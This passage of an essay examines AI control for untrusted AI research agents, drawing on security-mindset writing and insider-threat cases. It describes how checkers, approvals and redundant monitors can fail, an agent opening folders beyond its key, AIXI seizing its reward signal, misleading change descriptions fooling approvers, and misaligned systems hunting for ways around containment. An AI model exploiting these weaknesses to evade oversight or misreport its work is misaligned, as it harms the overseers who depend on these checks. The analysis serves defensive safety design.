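A company can accept all of this and still use AI for work that it can check. Chen and colleagues chose their ten faults partly because tests fixed in advance would decide whether a method worked, so an agent gained nothing by sounding convincing. Limits on access do help with this kind of work, because they protect the measurement. The agents' computer system prevented them from accessing the hidden test, and without that limit the scores would have meant much less.

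One return on such work is time. Wen and colleagues describe human researchers as the bottleneck in alignment, with far more promising directions than people to pursue them. Every well-specified problem that an agent takes over leaves someone free for a vaguer one. The overall gain depends on how much of the work is checkable. If checkable tasks take up a share $f$ of a project's hours, and AI does them $s$ times faster, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

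$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

If 60% of a project's hours go to work that can be checked, and AI does that work ten times faster than people, the project finishes about 2.2 times faster. Even if AI did its share instantly, the project would finish only 2.5 times faster, because people would still have to do the other 40% at their usual pace.

Untrusted AIs can also produce knowledge, including what Carlsmith calls evidence of danger, which can be much easier to check than evidence of safety. An agent can show that a model will lie under certain conditions with a single example that people can reproduce, whereas to show that the model will never lie, it would have to account for every situation the model might meet. A company can therefore set an untrusted AI to look for faults and act on any it finds, but should be only slightly reassured if it finds none.

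The time gained may not be enough if AI also speeds up capability research. Chen and colleagues expect that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took about half an hour to test, but some faults may appear only after a model has been working for days. The agents also have nothing to optimize when nobody knows how to measure a fault. If a company uses the same agents to build more capable models at full speed, it could complete more safety research than ever and still have less time to understand each model before the next one arrives.

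### Which work to hand over first

The best problems for controlled AI labour have several different measures of success, at least one of them hidden from the agent. When Chen and colleagues had agents improve a model on just one test, the improvement did not carry over to others. Suitable problems include developing training methods for known faults and running experiments with quick, measurable results. Searching for new faults is also suitable if people can reproduce what the agents report.

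The case for letting AI choose research directions depends on how much work a bad choice would waste. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from human researchers' ideas and let the agents choose their own ideas in another 30, and the two groups did about equally well. When a trial takes half an hour, the company can let agents follow their own ideas and see what works. But a project that will occupy ten people for a year has to be chosen before there are any results, and models' preferences among untested ideas have so far been little better than guesses.

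The evidence least supports letting AI decide whether the next model is safe. Agents could run many of the tests behind that decision and look for mistakes in each other's work. But no score can settle whether the tests cover the right dangers or how far their results depend on the same assumptions, so someone still has to judge both.

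## Security mindset and ordinary paranoia

Computer security specialists have long tried to describe a skill they call the security mindset, which means asking how someone could make a system fail and removing assumptions its safety depends on. People need this skill to judge whether a set of safety tests covers the right dangers, or whether several studies depend on the same assumption.

*The Security Mindset* (2008), by the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, is a well-known description of the idea. Schneier once opened a toy ant farm with a friend and found no ants, only a card to fill in with an address so that the company could post some. The friend was surprised that ants could come by post, but Schneier was more interested to learn that the company would send a tube of live ants to anyone he named. He reacted similarly to SmartWater, a liquid with a unique identifier that owners paint on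 their valuables to prove whose they are. He pointed out that he could paint it on someone else's valuables and then call the police.

Both products work well for the customer their designers had in mind. Schneier argues that engineers learn to make things work but seldom ask how they could be made to fail, and he blames this habit for insecure voting machines, payment cards and medical devices. For example, an engineer who designs the AI agent's temporary key will check that the agent can finish its job with it, while someone with a security mindset will also check what else the key gives access to.

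### Why an adversary is worse than chance

Programmers already spend much of their time preventing failures. *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017) uses arithmetic to explain why failures that someone causes deliberately need a different approach. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI. It is a fictional dialogue in which Coral, a security professional, explains the field to Amber, a philanthropist.

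Coral imagines a program that takes one kilobyte of input at a time. There are about $10^{2400}$ possible inputs, and suppose that $10^{100}$ of them make the program misbehave. The chance that a random input is bad is then

$$\frac{10^{100}}{10^{2400}} = 10^{-2300}$$

A program that had received a billion random inputs a second since the universe began would have received fewer than $10^{27}$ in total, and the chance that even one of them was bad would be below $10^{-2273}$. But if all the bad inputs begin with one particular piece of text, and that text appears in the program's code, an attacker who reads the code can type it in on the first attempt.

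A reader of CITP's *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"* (2008), a blog post by the Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten, gave a more everyday example. Some programs mark the end of an attachment with a random 32-byte string, which will almost never appear in the attachment by accident. But if the program builds the string from the computer's identity, the time and a counter, someone who knows all three can predict it and plant it in a document. The reader thought the odds of a match might then be 1 in 100 or better.

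Amber concludes that security is hard because the adversary may be smarter than the programmer. Coral replies that the search matters more than the adversary, because any process that selects for certain outcomes can push a system into states its designers never imagined. Training an AI is such a process, so the coding system in Shah and colleagues' example could learn to take shortcuts without intending any harm.

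Yudkowsky's *AI safety mindset* (2017) gives a purer case. AIXI is Marcus Hutter's mathematical design for an agent that maximises a reward signal. Hutter imagined that its creators would control the signal and use it to train the agent. Nick Hay, a student of Hutter's, pointed out that the agent could get more reward by taking control of the signal. The agent would then be working as designed, because seizing the signal is the best way to maximise it.

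Yudkowsky compares the two kinds of engineering in logical terms. A bridge builder needs to find one design $d$ that works, while a security engineer needs a design that survives every attack $a$ that an opponent can think of:

$$\exists d\;\, \text{works}(d) \qquad \text{compared with} \qquad \exists d\;\, \forall a\;\, \text{survives}(d, a)$$

He offers this only as a metaphor, and real bridges also have to withstand many different loads. But it explains why he starts by presuming a new security scheme is flawed, since a scheme that has survived every attack so far may still fail the next one.

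### The password file

Many programmers can imagine particular attacks and block each one, a skill Coral calls ordinary paranoia. It is the easier half of the security mindset, and people who have only that half may overestimate how safe they are. Coral's main example is the file where a computer stores its users' passwords.

A programmer who worries about theft might hide the password file in a special part of the disk. This works only if nobody can read that part, and the code that guards it may well contain bugs because it runs less often than ordinary code. The programmer could also encrypt the file, but the computer has to decrypt it to check a password, so the key must be stored somewhere too. Encrypting that key would require a second key, which must also be stored, and the same is true of every key added after it.

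Amber feels that two keys might be safer than one but that seven would be silly, and can't say why. A simple model suggests a reason. Suppose that a thief has a chance $r$ of finding any one key by searching for it. Suppose also that each piece of code written to hide a key has a chance $q$ of containing a bug that exposes the whole disk. If all these chances are independent, the thief's chance of getting the passwords when there are $n$ keys is

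$$1-(1-q)^n\,(1-r^n)$$

With $r$ at 10% and $q$ at 1%, the results are as follows.

| Hidden keys | Chance that the thief gets the passwords |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10.9% |
| 2 | 3.0% |
| 3 | 3.1% |
| 7 | 6.8% |

The second key helps a great deal, but the third makes security slightly worse. A thief who can read the whole disk doesn't need to search for keys, and each new hiding place could introduce a bug that lets a thief read the whole disk.

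Coral would have the computer store a one-way hash of each password instead of the password itself. A hash is a scrambled value that is easy to calculate from the password but impractical to reverse. When a user logs in, the computer hashes what the user typed and compares the two values. A thief who reads the file gets only hashes. Typing in a stolen hash doesn't work, because the computer hashes it again and gets a different value.

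Coral thinks a system's security rests on its safety story. Every version with hidden keys needs the claim that nobody can read certain parts of the disk. The version with hashes instead needs the claim that nobody can reverse the hash. If the programmer uses a standard hash function, specialists have probably spent years trying to break it, whereas perhaps nobody but the programmer who invented the hiding places ever examined them.

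Even then, Coral would worry that a user might choose "password" as a password, or that a thief might read a password from the computer's memory while the computer is checking it. Coral would still protect the file, in case the hash has an unknown flaw. Coral would also add a salt, which is random text that the computer mixes into each password before hashing it, so that a thief has to attack each password separately.

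Extra defences like these are welcome if they don't make the system harder to understand, but Coral wants one main defence that should hold by itself. Someone who applies twenty home-made ciphers in a row has no such defence, and Coral expects an intern at the US National Security Agency to crack the result in an afternoon. Yudkowsky's example of added complexity doing harm is the German Enigma machine, which scrambled letters by passing them through a series of wheels. Its designers added a reflector that sent each letter back through the wheels. As a side effect, the machine could never encode a letter as itself, which was extremely useful to codebreakers.

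### Failures that look harmless

Companies often send automatic emails, such as flight delay notices, that they don't want customers to answer. Some used an invented return address at a domain called "donotreply". According to Felten's CITP post, someone registered that domain and began to receive the replies. These included bounce messages for emails sent to mistyped addresses. Some had the original text attached, including bank statements and information about military bases in Iraq.

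Felten reasons that the companies knew they didn't own the domain, so they must have regarded any reply sent there as a harmless failure. They could have avoided the trouble by thinking carefully about what might arrive, or by deciding not to use an address they didn't control, without working out why it might matter. Felten prefers the second approach because it protects people who are not clever enough for the first. It would also have been easy here, since an internet standard mentioned by one of Felten's readers had already reserved some domain names that nobody can register.

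Similarly, Yudkowsky says that the OpenBSD project, which builds a secure operating system, treats any bug that causes a crash as a security flaw, even if nobody can see how an attacker would use it. The crash proves that the code doesn't behave as its developers believed, and they may be wrong about other parts of its behavior too. OpenBSD does, however, deliberately kill programs that attempt something outside the permissions they declared for themselves.

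Suppose the AI company's log shows that its agent opened another team's folder, changed nothing and went back to work. The agent's key was not supposed to open that folder, so the company was wrong about what the key opens, and nobody will know what else it opens until someone investigates. An ordinarily paranoid reviewer might still note that no harm was done and move on to something more urgent.

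This strictness suits the software around an AI better than the AI itself. Staff can specify exactly which folders a key should open, so any exception is a bug, but nobody can specify exactly how a trained model should respond to every request. Models also do odd things often enough that reviewers would get more alarms than they could handle if each one were treated as a breach.

### Writing the safety story down

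When Amber asks how to learn the deeper half of the skill, Coral suggests writing down the safety story, checking that it includes every factual assumption, and then asking yourself whether you really believe each one. Coral doubts that this exercise will work.

The statements have to describe neutral facts, without referring to what anyone wants. "Nobody can guess the password" is no good, because it only predicts that the attack will fail. "The password is too hard to guess" has a similar fault, since what counts as too hard depends on what the designer wants to prevent. After several attempts, Coral and Amber arrive at something like this:

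- Every password has at least 50 bits of entropy, so an attacker faces at least $2^{50}$ equally likely possibilities, or about $10^{15}$.
- The system rejects attempts that come less than one second apart.
- The attacker keeps trying for less than a month.
- The attacker has fewer than 300,000 connections open at once.

A month has about 2.6 million seconds, so the last three facts limit the attacker to about 780 billion guesses, less than a thousandth of the possible passwords. More usefully, the list lets anyone look for missing assumptions. This one leaves out the assumption that every guess goes through the login page. A thief who has copied the file of hashes can make guesses on another computer, where the one-second rule doesn't apply. At ten billion guesses a second, the thief could try all $2^{50}$ possibilities in about 31 hours.

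By this standard, the six assumptions behind a control scheme are too general. For example, "the access limits hold" just predicts that the AI will fail to get past them. A more neutral statement would be that the server holding the model weights accepts connections from only four named machines, and that none of the agent's programs run on those machines. Staff can check both facts now and recheck them later.

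The claim that the checker is competent is harder to restate neutrally. "The checker flagged 190 of 200 staged attempts" is a neutral statement that the company can check. But the safety argument also depends on how staged attempts compare with what a misaligned system would do, and a claim about that is difficult to state neutrally, let alone check.

Yudkowsky has the same trouble with alignment. In MIRI's dialogue, he tries to replace the belief that an AI won't want to kill anyone with a statement about which internal settings training can produce. He admits the result still contains too much language about goals.

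### Approval before the act

Yudkowsky steps out of the fiction to apply this way of thinking to AI. He had once proposed measuring how fast an AI was improving itself, in case it made a breakthrough unnoticed overnight. The person he was talking to thought such rapid improvement was unlikely. Yudkowsky replied that designers shouldn't have to guess. If the system suspends itself after a set amount of improvement and waits for a programmer to check it, they are protected whether the improvement takes a week or a millisecond.

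For the same reason, he recommends requiring approval before an agent acts. An operator with a stop button has to be present, notice the problem and react before the damage is done. If the agent can't act until the operator says yes, none of these conditions matters, and an operator who is away for an hour only delays the work.

Saltzer and Schroeder argued that systems should deny access by default. Yudkowsky wants to treat an AI's abilities the same way, so that an AI that discovers a new ability must wait for permission to use it. This is much harder to enforce than a limit on access. A company can withhold the key to a server, but a trained model has no separate switch for each thing it has learned to do, and a misaligned system might ignore an instruction to wait.

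Requiring approval means the company no longer has to assume that someone will react quickly enough, but it still has to assume that the approver understands the request and is paying attention. A person approving forty lines of scoring code has to see what the code does, and may stop reading closely after a hundred harmless requests.

### A search that should not be running

Coral goes further and argues that an AI that would hurt its operators if it had unlimited power is in some sense already trying to hurt them, and only lacks the ability. In Coral's view, designers should build a system that never searches for a way to do harm, rather than close off every route they can think of and hope the search finds nothing. Coral calls running such a search "a silly thing to do with computing power".

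This is an argument against control itself. An AI company that uses control accepts that its agent may be conducting such a search, and relies on access limits and checkers to make the search fail. From Coral's point of view, the company is hiding seven keys and hoping to outwit the agent. It may also underestimate the agent. Yudkowsky observes that people who propose to contain an AI, or to set several AIs against one another, tend to imagine the AIs giving up when they meet an obstacle. He prefers to ask what he would do in the AI's place if he refused to give up.

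Coral's rule is most useful to designers who can choose what their system searches for. The programmer decides whether the computer stores passwords, but AI developers don't choose a model's aims in the same way. They cannot tell whether the model is searching for ways to hurt them, so they cannot tell whether they are following the rule. The only sure way to follow it would be to run no untrusted AI at all. Some people would accept that, but the rule offers no guidance to a company that has decided to run untrusted AI.

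Defenders of control can also point out that Coral approves of a second line of defence, which is how Google DeepMind describes control. But Coral's extra defences back up a hash that there is good reason to trust, whereas control backs up alignment, which nobody can yet show has succeeded. A company using an untrusted AI would therefore be wise to plan as though control were its only defence.

A more promising response is to look for arrangements like password hashing, which lets a computer check a password without storing it. Similarly, the company can check a proof by machine without trusting the AI that wrote it. It can also keep the newest model's weights on a machine the agent can't reach, because the agent needs only the model's answers to rerun a test.

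Much of the work that companies want from AI doesn't allow this. An agent that repairs a scoring program has to be able to change it, and could use the same access to spoil the results. Nobody has found a way to allow the repair while preventing the damage. The company therefore has to rely on review and the ability to undo changes, and Coral's criticism then fully applies.

### A difference of kind or of degree

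Several readers told Schneier that good engineers think about failure too. One described choosing a bolt that will break before the expensive castings it holds together do. Another replied that engineers mostly consider failures with natural causes, such as floods and lightning strikes, while security professionals consider failures that somebody causes on purpose. This reader added that natural failures are often far more likely, so it can be wiser to listen to the engineer.

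A commenter on Felten's CITP post went further, writing that anyone who works with many programs running at once knows that a few billion events will produce, by chance, more devious failures than any human adversary could. He models accidental failures as deliberate attacks because, he said, it is the best way to do the job. Coral's arithmetic suggests, however, that some faults are so rare that no number of ordinary events would reveal them. Still, an engineer who looks for faults as an attacker would is already using the first half of the security mindset, even if they don't work in security.

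Yudkowsky acknowledges in MIRI's dialogue that the distinction between ordinary paranoia and the deeper skill of security mindset is his own rather than Schneier's. He has Amber raise the obvious objection that hashing the passwords is simply a cleverer idea than hiding keys. Coral concedes that real categories are often fuzzy but insists that the distinction remains whether one calls it qualitative or quantitative, which doesn't settle much as an argument.

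Some of the examples do look like differences of degree. Many websites require a capital letter, a number and a punctuation mark in every password. This rule accepts "rA1nbow!" and rejects a much stronger password made of four unrelated words, so Coral would measure unpredictability directly. That is clearly better, but it is still a password check, and a designer could arrive at it by improving the old rule step by step.

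Having many keys is not always a shallow defence either. Cryptographers sometimes split a key into shares and give each share to a different person, so that nobody can use the key alone. This can work well because stealing one share doesn't help with stealing the next. The seven keys were a poor defence because they were all on one disk.

The distinction seems more useful when applied to defences than to people. We can ask whether a safeguard still depends on the assumption that worried us in the first place. Hiding a password file still depends on no attacker reading it, an assumption that hashing the passwords removes. This is true whether the designer was a genius or copied the method from a textbook. Coral comes close to this view in recommending that ordinary paranoids learn the standard deep ideas and ask a professional to check their reasoning.

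### Teaching it and auditing it

Coral warns that some people may never acquire the deeper skill, even with a good explanation. If that is right, a company can't easily hire for the skill, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the staff have it. Coral also says that people without a security mindset always fail to secure a complex system, while people who have it sometimes fail. Yudkowsky takes this argument further in a second dialogue about leadership and the odds of success. The claim risks being circular, because it can't be tested if the only way to tell that designers have the mindset is that their system stayed secure.

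Schneier also suspected that the mindset is harder to teach than technical knowledge, but he admired a University of Washington course that tried to teach it. Its students reviewed the security of everyday things, such as traffic lights and safe deposit boxes. One student noticed that a car dealership had returned her car after a service when she gave only her last name. Coral mentions an exam that asked for the first 100 digits of pi, which forced students to find a way to cheat. Both exercises train people to notice attacks, which is the half that Coral thinks can be taught.

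That half doesn't seem especially rare. *Do CS Undergraduates Show Evidence of a Security Mindset without Formal Coursework?* (Jensen, Berland and Chatterjee, 2025) found that students could reason meaningfully about security before taking a course in it, although the study was exploratory.

For *The security mindset* (2023), Schoenmakers, Greene and colleagues interviewed 21 cybersecurity professionals. They noted that the term has no common definition and identified three connected parts: monitoring for anomalies, investigating them to find flaws, and evaluating how much those flaws matter in a larger context. These parts develop in different ways, which makes it less plausible that the mindset is a single trait people either have or lack. But everyone interviewed strongly identified as having the mindset, so the study can't show whether it makes systems safer. Some participants also described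 downsides, including strain on their mental health, tension at work and damage to personal relationships.

Evaluation keeps suspicion from taking over. *The Security Mindset and Threat Modeling*, a reading guide for a university course, starts from the premise that perfect security doesn't exist, so security is a matter of analysing risks. It asks students how to defend a system rationally when the mindset leads them to see strange dangers everywhere. Felten's advice to fix even harmless failures needs the same restraint, because a company that tried to remove every questionable assumption would never finish.

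An entry on the forum LessWrong points out that someone could keep finding and patching flaws in a design forever without making it secure. A secure system also needs a strong positive argument that it is secure. The ability to find flaws and the ability to make such an argument call for different kinds of audit. Flaw-finding can be checked by track record. Yudkowsky adopts Schneier's demand that anyone who vouches for a system's security show what they have broken, and would ask AI safety experts which flaws they have found in other people's proposals.

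An auditor can inspect a company's safety argument instead of testing its staff for a talent that can't be described. The auditor can ask the company to explain in neutral statements why its system is safe, then demand evidence for one of them or point out a missing assumption. The auditor may still overlook whatever the company overlooked, but the two can at least disagree about something specific.

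It helps to have someone other than the author look for gaps in an argument that a system is secure. Yudkowsky thinks people are reluctant to search hard for faults in their own ideas, and suggests the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber as a possible example. Schmidhuber proposed that an AI rewarded for finding better ways to compress what it observes would be drawn to science and art. Yudkowsky objected that it could get far more reward by creating encrypted streams of zeros and then revealing the key, since data that had looked random would then compress to almost nothing. Even people who can both build systems and look for flaws in them may need to do the two at separate times. One of Schneier's readers, a programmer who was also in charge of security at his company, found that he could not build things and try to break them on the same day.

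## What guarding against human insiders has taught

An auditor can test a company's safety story against what has gone wrong elsewhere. Banks, armies and nuclear sites have guarded against their own staff for decades, and some of their failures are well documented. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, by the nuclear security researcher Matthew Bunn and the political scientist Scott Sagan, collects a number of them for the managers of nuclear sites. Nuclear operators routinely tell one another about accidents, but they have no similar arrangement for security failures, so each site tends to learn only from its own.

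Bunn and Sagan chose cases in which something went wrong, so their guide cannot show how common such failures are. In an interview for Stanford News Service's *Insider threats often go undetected in high-security organizations, Stanford scholar finds*, Sagan described insider attacks as unlikely on any one day but likely over time. In 2014, 5.1 million Americans held security clearances. If only one in 100,000 of them betrayed the trust placed in them each year, there would still be about 50 annual cases.

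### The prime minister's guards

In June 1984, Indian forces attacked Sikh separatists who had taken over the Golden Temple in Amritsar. After death threats against the prime minister, Indira Gandhi, and her family, officials posted extra guards at her residence. The officer in charge of her personal security later said he had reorganised her protection to stop an attack from outside and had not foreseen one from inside the house.

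Other officials did suggest moving Sikh bodyguards to the outer perimeter. Gandhi refused, because she didn't see how she could call herself secular after removing one community from her own home. On 31 October, two of her Sikh guards, Beant Singh and Satwant Singh, killed her. Beant had served her for years and was her favourite, while Satwant was new. In *Insider Threats* (2017), a recorded panel discussion from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, Sagan says that one of the killers had arrived as part of the extra protection, and that the two had arranged to be on duty together.

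Gandhi's objection was partly reasonable, since the proposal sorted guards by religion rather than by anything they had done. But she was also relying on her liking for a man she spoke to often. Bunn and Sagan call this the halo effect, in which managers assume that a well-liked employee is trustworthy. An AI agent that has been helpful for a year could benefit from the same effect, and the coding system in Shah and colleagues' example got its wider permissions in much the same way.

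Bunn and Sagan report that guards were also responsible for 41% of insider thefts at guarded sites outside the nuclear industry. The figure comes from *Insider Crime*, a 1990 RAND study by Hoffman, Meyer and colleagues, where it is guards' share of crimes against guarded targets. The team began with 97 crimes that resembled a possible attack on a nuclear facility. They dropped 22, mostly for lack of information, and another 13 because the organisations, many of them banks and armoured-car companies, would not cooperate. None of the organisations in the remaining 62 cases had security equal to a nuclear site's.

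Hoffman and colleagues caution that such a selective sample can only describe the crimes in it. The 41% therefore can't be used to estimate how often guards steal or what share of all thefts they commit. It does show that an argument for safety should account for the guards. In a control scheme the checkers are the guards, and if a checker is an AI, the company needs evidence about its aims as well as the agent's.

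### Two managers under one threat

In 2004, the vault of the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland opened only if two managers worked together, the same safeguard that Saltzer and Schroeder admired in the two-key safe-deposit box. Thieves dressed as policemen went to the homes of two managers, took their families hostage and forced both managers to help them steal £26 million. Prosecutors later charged one of the two bank employees with taking part willingly, but he denied it and a court acquitted him.

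If the managers acted only under threat, a background check could not have helped, because there was nothing to find. The two-person rule assumes that whatever corrupts one person probably won't corrupt the other, and the thieves defeated it by putting the same pressure on both.

An AI agent would have an easier way to do this. If two people approve a change after reading the agent's own description of it, one misleading description may get past both. Their checks would be more independent if one read the code and the other ran it.

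Security planners often assume that an insider acts alone. In a survey that Bunn and Sagan cite, most nuclear security experts considered a single insider a highly credible threat, but none said the same of a group of insiders. The evidence on how often insiders cooperate is mixed. Conspiracies made up about 10% of the crimes in one database, but in a study of major heists that Bunn described to the Stanford panel, cases with several insiders were more common than cases with one. The two studies counted different crimes, so both findings may be right, but neither justifies designing only for a lone insider.

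### The ignored alarms at Y-12

The Y-12 complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, stores highly enriched uranium for the American nuclear weapons programme. It planned to spend about $150 million on security in 2012 and had a reputation as one of the most secure sites in the country. Before dawn on 28 July that year, three protesters, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through several fences and reached the building that holds the uranium, where they hammered on the wall and poured blood on it.

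The detectors on the fences worked, but *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (Department of Energy Office of Inspector General, 2012) reports that a fixed camera covering that part of the fence had been out of service for about six months. One officer broke the rules by using a movable camera instead, and missed the protesters even though they were in the picture. Another silenced an alarm without looking outside. Officers mistook the hammering for maintenance work. The first officer to drive out to the building noticed the protesters only when they walked up to the vehicle to surrender.

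According to Bunn and Sagan, a new detection system had been setting off ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the guards had apparently grown tired of checking them. Bunn told the Stanford panel that the site had tried to save money by building parts of the old system into the new one. The cameras that would normally have let guards check an alarm from their posts were broken, so somebody had to go and look.

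Fences, detectors, cameras and armed guards were meant to stop an intruder, but the detectors and cameras could only help if a guard believed an alarm and acted on it. The false alarms therefore weakened all of these layers at once.

Managers received a daily list of the broken equipment, but federal officials said they could not press the contractor for repairs as long as some substitute was in place, such as sending a guard to look. The officials' quarterly reports on the site were favourable and relied on the contractor's assessments of itself. In May 2012, a separate review had correctly found that the site was very likely to detect intruders, but it covered only the alarm system. An AI company could make the same mistake if it measured how often its checker flags a bad act but not what staff do next.

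### Exercises with the answers supplied

Nine years before the break-in, Y-12's guards did suspiciously well in an exercise. Mock attackers raided the site in four scenarios, with everyone wearing laser equipment that recorded who had been shot. A computer simulation had predicted that the guards would decisively lose two of the four, but they won them all, and the site manager asked for an investigation. *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004), a report by the Department of Energy's Office of Inspector General, confirms that two of the guards taking part had watched the simulations the day before.

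The inspectors interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors. Several described cheating that went back to the mid-1980s, under a series of contractors. Managers told guards which building and wall the attackers would target and whether there would be a diversion, in one case about three weeks before the exercise. Managers also replaced weaker guards with stronger ones and kept extra armed staff on standby. Some guards made themselves impossible to "kill" by removing the batteries from their laser equipment or covering its sensors with tape, mud or Vaseline.

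Bunn and Sagan report that the guard company, Wackenhut, received $2.2 million in bonuses for its performance in such exercises. They describe the cheating as established fact, but apart from the 2003 exercise the evidence is less certain. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General found the witnesses credible but had no documents to support their accounts, and two accused employees denied the allegations. In 2017, Bunn told the Stanford panel that nobody had fully confirmed the tampering with the laser equipment.

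The scandal did not end the problem. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General reported that, soon after the 2012 break-in, an inspector riding in a guard official's patrol vehicle found a copy of a test that guards were due to take the next day.

Evidence for a control scheme also depends on staged attacks. If a release date or a bonus depends on the result, everyone involved has a reason to prefer an easy attack. They can get one without cheating, by testing the dangers they have already prepared for. The accused employees at Y-12 gave a similar explanation, saying that training and exercises had both focused on the site's weakest points. A prediction that did not come from the guards exposed the 2003 exercise.

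### Seals and warning signs

Nuclear inspectors seal containers so they can later tell whether anyone has opened them. Johnston (2001), in *Tamper-indicating seals for nuclear disarmament and hazardous waste management*, found most of the seals then in use highly vulnerable to quick and simple attacks. Bunn and Sagan report that he studied 120 types, and that attackers could get past every one without leaving a sign that the usual inspection would notice. The attacks took about five minutes on average, with materials from a hardware shop. Some expensive fibre-optic seals did worse than simple ones when people used them as they do in the field.

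The result depends on the inspection as well as the seal, and Johnston thought better seals, or better use of the same seals, could change it. It also reflects what skilled attackers can do, which is more than most thieves could. But it means that an unbroken seal is much weaker evidence than it looks. The same is true of a log that shows no sign of tampering, unless someone has tried to alter it and been caught.

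People also usually show warning signs before they attack. Andrew Moore and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University studied insiders who had sabotaged computer systems. They found, as Bunn and Sagan report, that 97% had already behaved in ways that worried a supervisor or colleague. In 92% of cases, the sabotage followed a bad event at work, such as a dismissal or a dispute.

The study looked only at people who had committed sabotage, so it could not measure how many loyal employees also worry their colleagues. If 5% do, then at a company with 10,000 staff and one saboteur, the saboteur would be one of about 500 employees who worry their colleagues. The 97% figure therefore does not show that 97% of sabotage is preventable.

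Even a well-founded report can be unwelcome. At the Stanford Center for International Security and Cooperation panel, Bunn described a worker at Y-12 who reported that a colleague with rare skills in uranium processing was behaving strangely. Managers took the colleague off the work for a couple of weeks while they investigated. The worker's boss then complained that the whole team would fall behind, and Bunn doubts the worker will ever report anyone again.

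### How more guards can mean less security

Adding another layer of security, the obvious response to failures like these, may backfire. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, officials sent more guards to American nuclear sites. Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could increase the danger through common-cause failure, shirking and overcompensation.

Common-cause failure means that one fault defeats several safeguards at once. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints Sagan's example of a passenger jet. A spare engine can keep the plane in the air if another stops, but it can also catch fire and destroy the rest. Sagan assumes that 40% of engine failures are of this destructive kind. If each engine fails on a share $f$ of flights, and the plane can fly on any one engine, the chance of losing a plane with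 $n$ engines is

$$1-(1-0.4f)^n+(0.6f)^n$$

The table uses an invented failure rate of one flight in 1,000, which is far too high for a modern engine.

| Engines | Planes lost per 100,000 flights |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 80 |
| 3 | 120 |
| 4 | 160 |

A new guard can stop an attack or join one, as Satwant Singh did when he helped assassinate Indira Gandhi. Adding engines to an aircraft involves a similar tradeoff. Two engines are safer than one, but each engine after that adds more risk of fire than it removes risk of losing all power. Sagan reports that Boeing chose two engines for its 777 after an analysis of this kind.

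People may do less when they know that someone else is also responsible. This problem, called shirking, doesn't arise with engines, because they are unaware of one another. In 2009, Major Nidal Hasan of the US Army shot 13 people dead at Fort Hood in Texas. Almost a year earlier, the FBI had noticed him emailing a well-known al-Qaeda cleric. Amy Zegart, who studied the case, told the Stanford panel that FBI-led task forces in San Diego and Washington each thought the other was watching for further messages. Neither was, and 16 more messages sat unnoticed in an FBI database.

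Sagan uses "overcompensation" to mean taking greater risks because of a new safeguard. His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986. Two rubber rings sealed a joint in its booster rocket, the second as a backup for the first. The night before the launch, managers at the booster's manufacturer wanted to postpone because of the cold. They changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them of the second ring. The cold stiffened both rings, and both failed.

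Other writers blame political pressure to launch, or an engineering culture at NASA in which odd results had come to seem normal, so the case doesn't prove Sagan's point by itself. But an AI company could easily reason as those managers did. Once it has a checker, it may give its agent access it would otherwise have refused, and the agent's work could be more dangerous than it was without one.

### Three checks with one blind spot

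Suppose an AI company runs three checks on every change its agent makes, and each check misses 10% of bad changes. If the misses are independent, the chance that all three miss a bad change is $0.1^3$, or 0.1%. But if half of each check's misses have a common cause, such as a kind of sabotage that none of the checks can recognise, at least 5% of bad changes get past all three.

In general, let each of $n$ checks miss a share $m$ of bad changes, and let a fraction $s$ of those misses come from the common cause. The chance that every check misses is

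$$sm+(1-sm)\left(\frac{m-sm}{1-sm}\right)^n$$

The first term covers misses from the common cause. The second covers the remaining cases, in which the checks miss independently at a rate that keeps each check's overall miss rate at $m$.

| Checks | All miss, if independent | All miss, if half of misses share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5.0% |

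The third check and any after it add almost nothing here. Halving each check's miss rate would lower the chance that all three miss to 2.5%. Keeping the miss rates the same but making the checks different enough that only a tenth of their misses share a cause would lower it to 1.1%. A company with three checkers built on the same model might therefore gain more by replacing one with a mediocre checker of another kind than by improving all three.

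A company can partly test whether its checks share a fault by running them all on the same staged attacks and counting how often they fail together. Out of 1,000 attacks, about one would get past every check if the checks were independent, compared with about 50 if they shared the fault. However, staff who have the same blind spot as the checkers will not think to stage an attack that exploits it.

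### Bunn's reply

Before he and Sagan wrote their guide together, Bunn answered him in the same journal with *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004). Bunn agrees that guards affect one another and that planners should not treat them like spare parts. He adds to Sagan's list of problems that new guards may get less training and a hastier background check, and that existing guards may be exhausted from longer shifts. But he argues that this shows only that a site should think carefully about the size of its guard force, not that more guards would fail to help.

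How much extra guards help depends on how quickly shirking grows. In Sagan's model, a lone guard has a 75% chance of stopping an attack, and each extra guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's chance, so it falls to zero with six guards. Bunn instead had each extra guard reduce everyone's chance by 15% of its current value, and he also tried 5%. If each guard's chance is $e$ and one success is enough, a force of $n$ guards stops the attack with probability $1-(1-e)^n$, which gives these results.

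| Guards | Sagan: lose 15 points each time | Bunn: lose 15% each time | Bunn: lose 5% each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

In Sagan's version, two guards is the best number, while in Bunn's mildest version security is still improving at six. Bunn finds his versions more plausible because experienced people around the world protect sites with large forces, but he acknowledges that no public data show how security actually changes with the number of guards.

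He also describes how a larger guard force helps. Guards who expect to be outgunned may run away, and some at American nuclear plants admitted that they would. A larger force can also station two people wherever one traitor could cause a catastrophe. And one traitor among five guards could decide a fight against three attackers, but one among 20 probably could not.

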